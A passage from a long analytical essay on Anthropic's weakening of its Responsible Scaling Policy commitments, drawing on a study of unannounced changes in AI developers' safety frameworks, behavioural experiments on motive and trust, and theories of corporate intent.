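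Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who admitted that he and others had made the commitments sound too firm, said that no version explained how to read the word "commitment" in a document that the company expected to amend. He said that the early versions had "ambiguities you could drive a truck through" and that there was no secret internal version with clearer rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked when the company decided that the commitments were not firm, but Thomas doubted that there was ever such a moment.

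If Thomas is right, an accusation of lying would be hard to prove, because Anthropic's leaders may never have definitely decided what to do if keeping the policy required great sacrifices. An accusation of carelessness would be much easier to support. On the public evidence, someone who only read the policy saw a plan that was worded as a commitment but that Anthropic could amend. If employees personally assured someone that Anthropic would stop, that person has a better claim that a promise was made and broken.

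### Who relied on it

Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked what Anthropic had gained from the impression of firmness. He suspected that the company or its staff had used the commitments in four ways, and Thomas answered each point:

| Suspected use | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|
| Dismissing and undermining critics | He expected that this had happened, but thought people had taken Hubinger's comment out of context |
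| Recruiting people who cared about safety | The policy played some role, though talk of not pushing the frontier played a bigger one. He regretted any part he had in this |
| Arguing for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to harder rules | He thought the aim was to make such rules more likely, by showing that they worked at companies |
| Attracting investors who cared about safety | He would not comment on fundraising, but noted that one early round, the Series A, came well before the policy |

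Ó hÉigeartaigh said he could not confirm the point about investors. Thomas answered the point about recruitment from memory, and he works for the company in question. His answer was partly against the company's interest, so it is more believable than a denial would have been.

Karnofsky accepted that the complaints about reliance probably had some truth in them, but he was surprised by how few specifics people gave about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Most of what he had seen was the one quotation from Hubinger. This is a fair challenge to the critics. A recruiter's email, or a note someone wrote while deciding whether to take a job, would be better evidence than a recollection several years later.

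Some of the alleged reliance was spread across more people. thezvi writes that many people worried about AI saw policies like Anthropic's as a compromise, in which companies could carry on for now because they would have to stop if they couldn't meet the conditions. Habryka thinks around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding moved towards plans that combined tests of dangerous capabilities with commitments to act on the results, though another researcher thought he was overstating it. Even if the figure is right, those people had other reasons for choosing this work, including the hope that governments would adopt the same rules.

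thezvi argues that Anthropic benefited so much from the impression that outsiders can't reasonably treat it as an accident. But a company can benefit from a misunderstanding without knowing about it, so the benefit alone doesn't show bad faith.

### What good faith requires of a reviser

Scanlon's weaker duties apply even if the old policy wasn't quite a promise. A developer whose policy has led people to make plans should help them avoid losses when it changes that policy, and should not profit from their mistakes. In practice, it should give notice, identify the changes, give the real reason for them and correct false impressions.

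Notice is useful only if it comes before the commitment falls due. Version 3.0 did reasonably well here, because Anthropic gave up the safeguards for higher safety levels before it had a model that required them. The May 2025 revision did worse. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to, so anyone who objected had very little time to say so.

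Identification means telling readers which commitments have changed. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. The main version history did not flag the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it, as the newsletter later noted in an update. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but in a place where a journalist looking for it could still miss it. When Obsolete asked about the old commitment, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could update the policy at any time, saying it had a defined process for doing so. Karnofsky makes a similar point about version 3.0, which took him about a year of hard work. A slow process protects people from rash changes, but they still need to be told which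 commitments changed.

The real reason matters because people use it to predict which other commitments might change, and a pretext would lead them to watch the wrong ones. But good faith does not require everyone in the company to have the same reason. Karnofsky's explanation differs from the company's, and he says he believes both are honest.

The duty to correct a false impression begins when the misunderstanding becomes visible, which may be years before any revision. Habryka thinks Hubinger should have told the critic that the policy committed Anthropic to nothing and only described its current intentions. That description would have understated a document that repeatedly used the word "commit". But a sentence such as "we intend to pause under these conditions, and our board can change them" would have been accurate and short enough to include in any conversation about the policy.

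The same problem came up again after the revision. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected that the company had just spent much effort explaining that its policy was not that kind of commitment, and suggested "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which thezvi also rejected. Thomas's phrase seems accurate to people who know how the policy works, but a newcomer could easily misunderstand it as people misunderstood the old one.

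### Whether openness is enough

A developer could do all of this and still wrong someone. Imagine an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 because a senior employee assured her that the company would stop if it could not make its models safe. In February 2026, she is promptly and fully informed that the company has dropped the commitment. She can resign, but she can't take back two years of work that helped put the company in a position she would not have chosen to help it reach. On Scanlon's account, she has a complaint because a warning does not cancel an assurance. On Owens's account, she also has one if the employee had the standing to make promises for the company.

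Anthropic could reply that the policy always said it could change, and that she relied on anything more at her own risk. That would be a good reply to someone who had only read the policy, but it is a poor one here because she raised the doubt and a drafter told her she was being lazy.

A stronger defence is that keeping the promise would have done harm. Scanlon allows breaking a promise with special justification, and if pausing alone would have let less careful developers take the lead, Anthropic may have been right to break its promise. But it would still have some duties to the people who relied on that promise. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take a stranger to hospital does nothing wrong, but still owes the friend an explanation and some attempt to make up for it.

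Anthropic's obvious substitute would be to push for the regulation that was supposed to make a pause unnecessary or universal. Under its earlier escape clause, Anthropic had to do something similar before it could relax the safeguards. Version 3.0 keeps a little of this requirement. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must discuss in its Risk Report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, thought this far too little. He wanted Dario Amodei to say openly that a pause was possible and desirable, and argued that a company forced by its incentives to abandon safety measures should be "screaming from the rooftops". Karnofsky disagrees with him more about politics than about what Anthropic owes. He thinks Anthropic would look deluded if it raised the alarm alone in the present climate.

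### How often developers identify their changes

Most of these requirements are hard to check from outside, but identification is an exception. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared what developers changed in their frameworks with what they told readers they had changed. It covers 43 framework texts, which are all the public versions Zhu could find from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul. It also covers nine changelogs, marked-up texts and announcements that explained the revisions. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file without changing its version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same version label.

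Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

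Some companies disclosed the change plainly. Meta stated in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Others left it out. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, later kept only a discretionary clause about outside testing, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Some announcements were partial, identifying the group of commitments affected but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it had gone from reviewing it every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve.

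xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu calculated the rates from the other eight, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts said nothing about 118 of them and partially announced another 134. On the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, developers left 252 of the 392 changes unannounced, or 64% (with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%). The lenient reading counts only complete silence and gives 30% (26% to 35%).

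| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
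| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at more than 14,000 words, yet it left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced on the strict reading. One of these ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Developers that listed more separate items tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A marked-up text avoids omissions by showing every edit. Anthropic's marked-up text for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, including two that the written summaries had not properly announced. Anthropic has published marked-up texts for five of the seven Anthropic revisions that Zhu counted, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

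Zhu's coding also shows that in October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the 2023 sentence about pausing with a softer promise to reduce interim risk. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Some duties to pause survived until version 3.0, such as a duty to stop training a model if the required security was not ready. The outcry came over the removal of these remaining duties, which Anthropic announced and explained at length.

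Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48%. Zhu counted a change as weakening when it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but leaving out those cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. If the direction of a change made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. Zhu's test gives a probability of about 2%, but it treats every change as independent, and changes within one revision usually aren't.

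Zhu considers two explanations, both from the study of organisations, for why some changes go unmentioned in a changelog. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. If the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they intended, they will miss changes elsewhere in the document. But people who overlook changes by accident should overlook strengthenings about as often as weakenings. The second explanation, from John Meyer and Brian Rowan and later Nils Brunsson, is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. Unlike the first, it predicts that unflattering changes will be harder to see.

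The innocent explanation could still hold if accidents tend to produce weakenings, since someone who shortens a long policy can easily delete a duty without noticing but will rarely create one. But then weakenings should be completely missing from the developers' accounts more often than strengthenings, and they hardly are. On the lenient reading the rates are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of the gap comes from partial announcements, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. The developers usually mentioned the subject but were vaguer when the news was bad. The gap therefore seems to have more to do with how they presented changes than with whether they noticed them, although Zhu does not infer intent and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

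The coding is least reliable in distinguishing full from partial announcements. A Claude model helped with the first round, other runs and versions of Claude did the checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Two of the eight revisions came from Claude's developer. In rating how clearly developers had announced changes, two of the checking models scored about 0.6 for agreement with the final codes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings shrank but remained. The study also doesn't compare AI with other industries, so it can't show whether AI developers are unusually bad at explaining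 their revisions.

An unannounced weakening fails the test of identification whatever caused it, but it does not show that anybody meant to hide something. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which goes beyond existing laws that require them to justify or explain revisions. Under such a rule, somebody would have to compare the old and new texts line by line and vouch for the list. If the list left out a weakening, the developer would find it much harder to explain the omission as an oversight.

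## What experiments show about motives and trust

Most readers would probably forgive a developer more easily for accidentally leaving a weakened commitment out of its list of changes than for doing so on purpose, although the list is equally incomplete either way. Economists and psychologists have studied reactions like this by keeping an outcome the same and varying how it came about. Their results describe how people respond to motives, which isn't always how an assessor should respond to them.

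### Choice and chance

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, had 112 students in Zurich play a game in pairs for real money. Each player started with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. The first player could take as many as 6 points from the second or give as many as 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second player could then reward the first by handing over points, or punish the first by spending points, each of which removed three of the first player's points.

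In one version, the first player decided what to do. In the other, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to decide the first player's move. Falk and colleagues matched the odds of each move to how often people had chosen it in an earlier run of the game, so that the dice would not seem harsher than a person. Of the second players, 33 responded to a person's choice and 23 to the dice, and all of them stated in advance how they would respond to each possible move.

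| First player's move | Average effect of the response on the first player, if the player chose | If the dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 points | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Gives 3 points | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 points | +6.55 | +1.39 |

When second players lost 6 points because of a dice roll, they imposed a penalty more than 80% smaller than when a person chose to take the points. Outcomes still mattered a little, since 39% of second players rewarded or punished someone for the result of a roll. Another 30% neither rewarded nor punished anyone, regardless of the roll, but nobody did that when a person had made the choice.

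The groups were small, and a referee pointed out that the method might exaggerate the difference, because someone planning ahead may not feel the anger that an unlucky roll would provoke in the moment. Several earlier experiments had found little or no sign that people reward good intentions. Falk and colleagues think this was partly because the first players in some of those games could choose how kind to be but could not hurt anyone.

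This experiment compares a choice with an accident, not two different motives. Alder and Birch both chose to drop their pause commitments, Alder because of the failed measurements and Birch because of the share sale. People who punish a choice more than a roll of the dice may still treat Alder and Birch alike.

Falk and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which one player proposed a division of 10 points and the other could reject it. The proposal was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, but the alternative available to the proposer varied. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the proposal, compared with 9% when the only alternative was to keep all 10 points. Responders apparently inferred the proposer's intentions from the option the proposer had turned down.

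This may be why, as Falk and colleagues note, politicians and business leaders so often claim that "there is no alternative." Anthropic's collective-action argument, that pausing alone would not have made the world safer, is partly a claim of this kind. People who accept it will probably blame the company less. But Anthropic did have alternatives, such as keeping the pause commitment and relying on the escape clause if necessary. An assessor can compare these with Anthropic's choice without having to guess its motive.

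People also give credit for good intentions that turn out badly. In Charness and Levine's experiment (*Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, 2007), a firm chose a wage, and luck then raised or lowered what the worker received. Some workers got a medium wage because a generous firm had been unlucky, and others got one because a stingy firm had been lucky. The workers with generous firms responded much more positively. Overall, how workers rewarded or punished firms depended strongly on the wage the firm chose and more modestly on what the worker received.

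This suggests that people would be fairly forgiving of Alder, whose sincere promise failed because of a measurement problem, if they knew the promise was sincere. The experimenters made the firm's intention plain by separating its decision from luck, but an outsider reading identical announcements from Alder and Birch sees only the final text.

### The same error, from ignorance or on purpose

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) came closer to comparing two motives. Students imagined that they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a videotaped interview with a candidate. In every version, the recruiter had heard that the candidate once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it intentionally.

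In a pilot study with 71 students, an accusation alone sharply reduced willingness to hire a job candidate. On a seven-point scale, average willingness fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation was ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it was dishonesty, although the recruiter had no evidence for either. People seem ready to act on hearsay about a motive, so an assessor who publishes a suspicion could seriously harm an honest company.

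In the first main study, with 200 participants, the candidate either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

| Accusation and response | Rating of her integrity (1–7) | Willingness to hire her (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance, denied | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty, denied | 4.39 | 4.45 |

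An apology worked better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but worse when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues argue that people infer little about someone's ability from one failure, because competent people sometimes perform badly. But people believe that only a dishonest person would deliberately file a false tax return, so admitting it once seems to convince them that the person is dishonest. In the economic model of reputation, competitors reason in much the same way, and a monopolist that gives in once can never look strong to them again.

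In a second study, with 444 participants, the students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that the candidate was guilty or innocent. A guilty candidate who had denied the accusation was therefore known to have lied. Among guilty candidates accused of ignorance, one who had denied it received an integrity rating of 2.62, compared with 4.60 for one who had apologised. The lower rating was practically the same as the 2.63 given to a candidate who admitted falsifying the return on purpose.

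When the accusation was dishonesty, a candidate who falsely denied it received nearly the same integrity rating (2.72) as one who confessed (2.63). The false denial reduced willingness to hire her from 4.07 to 2.82, but it did little or no harm on most of the other measures. Kim and colleagues considered this irrational and advised managers to give people stronger reasons to be honest. Similarly, an AI company that weakened a safety commitment for a bad motive may have little to lose by inventing a better motive. Assessors can reduce that danger by giving real credit for an embarrassing admission.

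The second study also gives some reason not to judge by motive alone. Among guilty candidates who had apologised, participants were about as willing to hire the dishonest one (4.07) as the ignorant one (4.21). They thought the dishonest candidate was far more competent, and a firm has good reason to avoid an accountant who doesn't know the tax rules. This near-tie may not be reliable, since the ignorant candidate was a full point ahead in the first study. In the second, the board's ruling said both guilty candidates had committed "malfeasance", which may have made them seem more alike. But assessors face a similar problem with a developer that honestly promises to act on a threshold it can't measure.

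The tax return was equally wrong in every version, so much of the reaction depended on whether the accuser described it as a failure of competence or of integrity. A weakened safety commitment can also be described in either way. Karnofsky describes version 3.0 as mainly a correction of design flaws, which makes the earlier failure one of competence. Critics who suspected that Anthropic cared more about sales were alleging a failure of integrity. A company would benefit if the public accepted the competence explanation, whether or not it was true. This is a reason to look for evidence of the flaws themselves, such as records of staff struggling to apply the old thresholds, though not a reason to disbelieve Karnofsky.

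Researchers have extended this distinction from individuals to organisations. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, who study organisations' apologies, write that earlier work shows integrity failures destroy more trust than competence failures do, and that apologies restore less of the trust lost.

### Trust after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tracked trust over several rounds of a game with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned what the partner had decided even if they kept the $6, so they all observed the same conduct.

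Half the participants received a false assurance before each of the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you," and the other half received no message. Before the third round, the partner could send a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither.

The table shows, in percentage points, how these messages changed the share of participants who passed their money. The first column compares deceived participants with those who weren't deceived, when neither group received a promise or an apology. The other two columns show how much a promise raised that share.

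| Round | Effect of earlier lies | Effect of a promise, no earlier lies | Effect of a promise after lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long run (estimated) | −37 | 0 | +8 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, when both groups had just lost their trust. Over the next few rounds, the participants who had not been deceived began to trust the partner again, while the deceived ones held back. If the partner had not lied, a promise greatly sped up the recovery of trust. By round 6 the promise made little difference, because three rounds of good conduct had been about as persuasive. After a lie, the promise had almost no effect at first.

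Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers," but their evidence for "never" is fairly weak. They got the long-run figures by extending a statistical model beyond the rounds people played, and the estimates are so uncertain that the lasting gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 70. A safer conclusion is that deception slowed recovery a lot over the period they observed.

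The experiment also doesn't compare a sincere promise that was later broken with an insincere one. The deceived participants had received two false promises, and the others had received none, so some of the damage could have come from the partner's failure to do what they said. A partner who meant to return $12 and then changed their mind would have sent the same message and returned the same amount, although a change of mind would be hard to believe the second time. To separate the effect of insincerity from the effect of a broken promise, the experimenters would have needed another group who knew that the partner had meant the promise when making it.

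The results still suggest that after a developer weakens a commitment, a new promise does most to restore trust when nobody thinks the old one was a lie. People who consider Anthropic's 2023 policy an honest mistake may trust its new goals and Risk Reports straight away, but those who think the company deceived them will probably wait for several candid reports first.

An apology had no significant effect in this experiment, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results. The content of the apologies may explain the difference. The job candidate said she was sorry and that it would not happen again, while Schweitzer and colleagues tested regret and promises separately. Her assurance about the future, rather than her regret, may have helped her. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that their apology offered no explanation or compensation and didn't mention the lies.

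Lasting distrust cost both the participants and the partner money. From round 3 on, the partner returned $9 every time, so anyone who kept their $6 gave up $3. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that in the long run the two players together would earn $12.28 a round after deception and $16.72 without it. Likewise, an assessor who refuses to believe anything from a company that once misled the public may ignore accurate warnings in its later reports.

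### Mixed motives

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments in which people judged efforts that helped both a charity and the person making them more harshly than similar efforts that helped no charity.

In the first experiment, as TIME describes it, participants read about a man who offered to volunteer at a woman's workplace because he hoped to impress her. Some read that she worked in a coffee shop and others that she worked in a homeless shelter. His motive was the same in both versions, but at the shelter he would also be helping people who needed it. Hazlitt's *Why We Prefer Shameless Selfishness to Tainted Altruism* describes another experiment, in which participants judged a business owner who gave millions to charity for the publicity much more harshly than one who spent the same amount on advertising.

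The bias affected moral ratings and also reduced people's stated willingness to hire someone or buy a company's products. Participants didn't seem to assume that the profit came out of the charity's share. Newman and Cain suggest the bias may arise because people keep relationships based on concern for others separate from those based on costs and benefits, and dislike seeing the two mixed.

It can be reasonable to admire someone less after learning that he gave to charity only for publicity. It is harder to see why he deserves less admiration than someone with the same ambition who gave nothing, and participants seemed to reconsider when they made that comparison. In an experiment about the clothing company Gap, which was giving half the profits from some products to charity, they rated the company poorly after a reminder that it kept the other half, but more highly when the researchers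 asked them to consider that it did not have to donate anything. Newman told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect "can be framed away and appears to be pretty malleable."

An assessor could easily make the same mistake with AI companies. Suppose one developer tightens the security around its model weights because a bank insists on it, then advertises the change as a service to the public. A second developer has no such customer and does nothing. An assessor who disliked the first developer's motive might rate its security below the second's, even though the first developer's weights are harder to steal.

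However, reminding people that the company "didn't have to" can also mislead them. Gap had said it would donate half the profits. If it had cut the donation to a quarter after people bought the products, it would still have given something, but its customers would have had good reason to complain. Anthropic, too, could have published no safety framework at all. This matters for judging how much protection version 3.0 provides, but it doesn't address the complaint of people who relied on the stronger promises in earlier versions.

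*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites mainly because their condemnation of a wrong falsely implies that they don't commit it themselves. In the paper's experiments, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who directly lied about behaving well. They were far more forgiving of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted doing it. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help. On this account, a developer that criticised its rivals' safety practices while quietly weakening its own would be judged especially harshly, though less so if it said plainly which of its commitments it had weakened.

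### From students to AI companies

Most of these participants were students dealing with a stranger for about an hour. Those in Zurich earned about 22 to 24 francs on average, including a fee for turning up. An AI company has far more at stake, and its critics may have known its staff for years. The length of a relationship could matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denying it after short interactions, but less well after longer ones. They expected their own results to hold in longer relationships but had not tested this.

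People may also be less shocked by a commercial motive in a company than in a friend, because they expect companies to want to make money. But this might not hold for a company that has presented itself as unusually careful. The Gap experiment suggests that people do penalise companies for mixed motives, though a clothing company that donates to charity is quite different from an AI developer that weakens a promise about dangerous models.

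The participants in the money games were also victims of the wrong, while those in the hiring studies judged what someone had done to others. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that people react differently when they have suffered the wrong themselves, which could also help explain why the apology in their experiment failed. Assessors are usually in the position of the hiring managers. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its pause commitment is more like a player who passed the $6 and got nothing back. That person may stay suspicious for longer than an assessor, even if the assessor has misjudged nothing.

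These experiments are most useful for predicting how the public will react to a motive. An assessor may need to predict this because the reaction is one of the consequences of a revision, and it can do harm even when it is unfair. TIME recounts the case of Daniel Pallotta, who paid himself $400,000 a year to run a company that raised money for charities. After his salary became widely known and the company closed, the revenue from one charitable fundraiser fell from $71 million to $11 million. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but it is not clear that the critics of his pay helped the charities.

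The experiments are less useful for deciding whether the credibility view is right, because they don't test whether distrust is accurate. Participants treated deception as a sign of how someone would behave later, but in Schweitzer and colleagues' game the experimenters had decided in advance that the partner would return $9 from round 3 onwards, whether or not that partner had lied. The job candidate was an actor, so nobody could follow her career to see whether she filed another false return.

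A more relevant experiment would have people forecast real companies' behaviour. Researchers could show two groups the same weakened commitment and give only one group the available evidence about motive. Both groups would estimate how likely the company was to keep each of several other commitments over the next year. If the group with the extra evidence made better forecasts, assessors would have a good reason to use such evidence. If that group became more suspicious but no more accurate, assessors would do better to rely on the company's record.

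## Whether a company has a single motive

Giving forecasters evidence about a company's motive makes sense only if the company has a single motive. Alder and Birch each did, because the leaders within each company agreed with one another. At a real AI developer, one person may draft a revision, another may defend it to journalists, and a board may approve it, each for a different reason.

### Three views of corporate motive

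The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act for reasons of its own. Every company has an internal decision structure, with an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. French held that if a decision follows those rules and carries out established policy, the company acted for a corporate reason, whatever private reasons its executives had. In one of his examples, three executives vote on whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel.

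Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a related position, the corporate-agent view, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They count anything as an agent if it has goals and beliefs and acts on them fairly consistently, and they think a company can qualify.

On the individualist view, only people have motives. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* applies this view to legislatures. Each legislator has intentions, but what the legislature passes also depends on who controls the agenda and the order of the votes, so the result doesn't express a single will. For a company, this means that once we know why each director voted as they did, there is no further corporate motive to find.

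Many lawyers share Shepsle's doubt. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) describes several rival schools of legal thought which agree that a large body has no subjective intention about the difficult issues that reach the courts. Such a body could still have intentions about simpler matters. Anthropic's directors presumably all meant to end the general duty to pause. On harder points, people at the company may never have agreed. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop even sophisticated employees from stealing model weights, while others thought it was meant to be less demanding.

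Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction. Doerfler attributes this to Congress lacking the structure of delegation that a corporation has, rather than to the usual explanation that members' intentions are hard to add up. If this is right, arguments about legislatures don't transfer easily to companies. When a board authorises a chief executive to decide for it, the chief executive's reasons can plausibly be treated as the company's. This is less plausible when the board itself votes, because it then works rather like a small legislature.

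On the pattern view, to name a company's motive is to say what its decisions reliably respond to. Saying that competition drives Anthropic means that Anthropic's decisions change predictably when its rivals advance. Victoria Nourse takes a similar approach to legislatures in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, where she rejects what she calls "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups do make decisions, and that we can look for the meaning of those decisions in their context without imagining a collective mind.

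Anthropic's work against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) fits the pattern view. Karnofsky says staff had to build filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partners to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks the result would have been weak if the scaling policy had not made strong safeguards a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

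Someone trying to predict whether the filters would stay strong would probably have learned more from the policy than from a survey of employees' motives, even if, as an individualist can reply, each employee just wanted to do their job and avoid annoying the leadership.

### Three directors with three reasons

A third hypothetical developer, Cedar, has three directors, Ito, Marsh and Okafor, who vote unanimously to drop its pause commitment. Ito votes this way because nobody can measure the threshold, Marsh because rivals are ahead, and Okafor because a pause would cost revenue. Each considers the other two reasons insufficient.

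No reason had majority support, and none was necessary. If Okafor had not cared about revenue, the board would still have dropped the commitment by two votes to one, and the same is true of the other two reasons. None was sufficient either, because one vote would not have been enough. Cedar could therefore answer a critic who says it did it for the money by pointing out that it didn't need Okafor's vote. But if that were enough to dismiss the charge, Cedar could dismiss the other two reasons in the same way, and a unanimous decision would have no reason behind it.

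Which reasons were necessary also depends on the voting rule. If Cedar's rules had required unanimity, all three reasons would have been necessary, including the revenue, even though the directors' thoughts would have been the same.

An assessor who takes the pattern view would ask how Cedar's directors would vote in other circumstances. Suppose each of the three conditions (an unmeasurable threshold, rivals ahead, revenue at stake) is present half the time, independently of the others, and each director votes to drop a commitment only when their own condition is present. When revenue is at stake, Okafor votes to drop it and needs only one other director to agree, which happens three times in four. When revenue isn't at stake, Ito and Marsh must both vote to drop it, which happens one time in four.

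Cedar's commitments are therefore three times as likely to fail when revenue is at stake, although two of its directors never vote on that basis. The commitments are as sensitive to measurement problems and to rivals as they are to revenue. An assessor should still worry about Cedar's expensive commitments, even though it would be wrong to say that Cedar puts revenue first.

### The discursive dilemma

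Cedar's vote is an example of what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the directors agree that they should drop the commitment only if at least one of the three reasons is good enough, and they vote on each reason as well as on the decision:

| | Is the measurement problem reason enough? | Are rivals reason enough? | Is revenue reason enough? | Drop the commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
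| Ito | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Marsh | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Okafor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board rejects every reason for a decision it makes unanimously. Cedar would keep its commitment if the directors voted only on the reasons and let those votes determine the decision, but it drops the commitment if they vote only on the decision itself.

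List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can treat all members alike, settle every question by the same rule, and guarantee consistent group views whatever the members think. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own.

But their theorem is about judgements, and a motive can differ from a judgement. Okafor might agree with Ito that the measurement problem was reason enough and still have voted as he did because of the revenue.

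Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) normally has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Someone therefore has to judge how much that argument counted. The policy does not require the directors to agree on their reasons when the board changes the policy itself.

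### An explanation that only one director believes

Cedar asks Ito to write its public explanation. She writes that the board dropped the commitment because nobody could measure the threshold. That was her own reason, and she thinks it is a good one. But the explanation omits the reasons of Marsh and Okafor, whose two votes would have been enough without hers. If Marsh and Okafor approve the explanation knowing that it omits their reasons, they are using it as a pretext, though Ito is not.

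If Cedar's scientists found a way to measure the threshold, anyone who believed the explanation would expect the board to restore the commitment. Ito would vote to restore it but lose two to one.

Lawyers have a similar problem with the reports that legislators write about a bill. Solan mentions a common objection, that these reports can't show what the legislature intended because they don't represent every member's views. Bell proposes that the explanations should count instead because the legislature has proclaimed them in public and has a duty to explain its laws. On this approach, Cedar would have to answer for Ito's explanation whether or not her colleagues believed it. Once the measurement problem was solved, critics could ask Cedar to restore the commitment or publish another reason for refusing. But anyone trying to predict the vote would still need to know about Marsh and Okafor.

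Cedar could avoid most of this trouble by announcing that its directors had different reasons and listing them, though the list could mislead readers who assume that every director accepted everything on it. Anthropic went further than a list when it announced version 3.0. It attributed the problem to "the combination" of ambiguous thresholds, the political climate and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. That is a single argument with three parts, and the people who approved the revision may or may not all have accepted it.

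### Who decided on version 3.0

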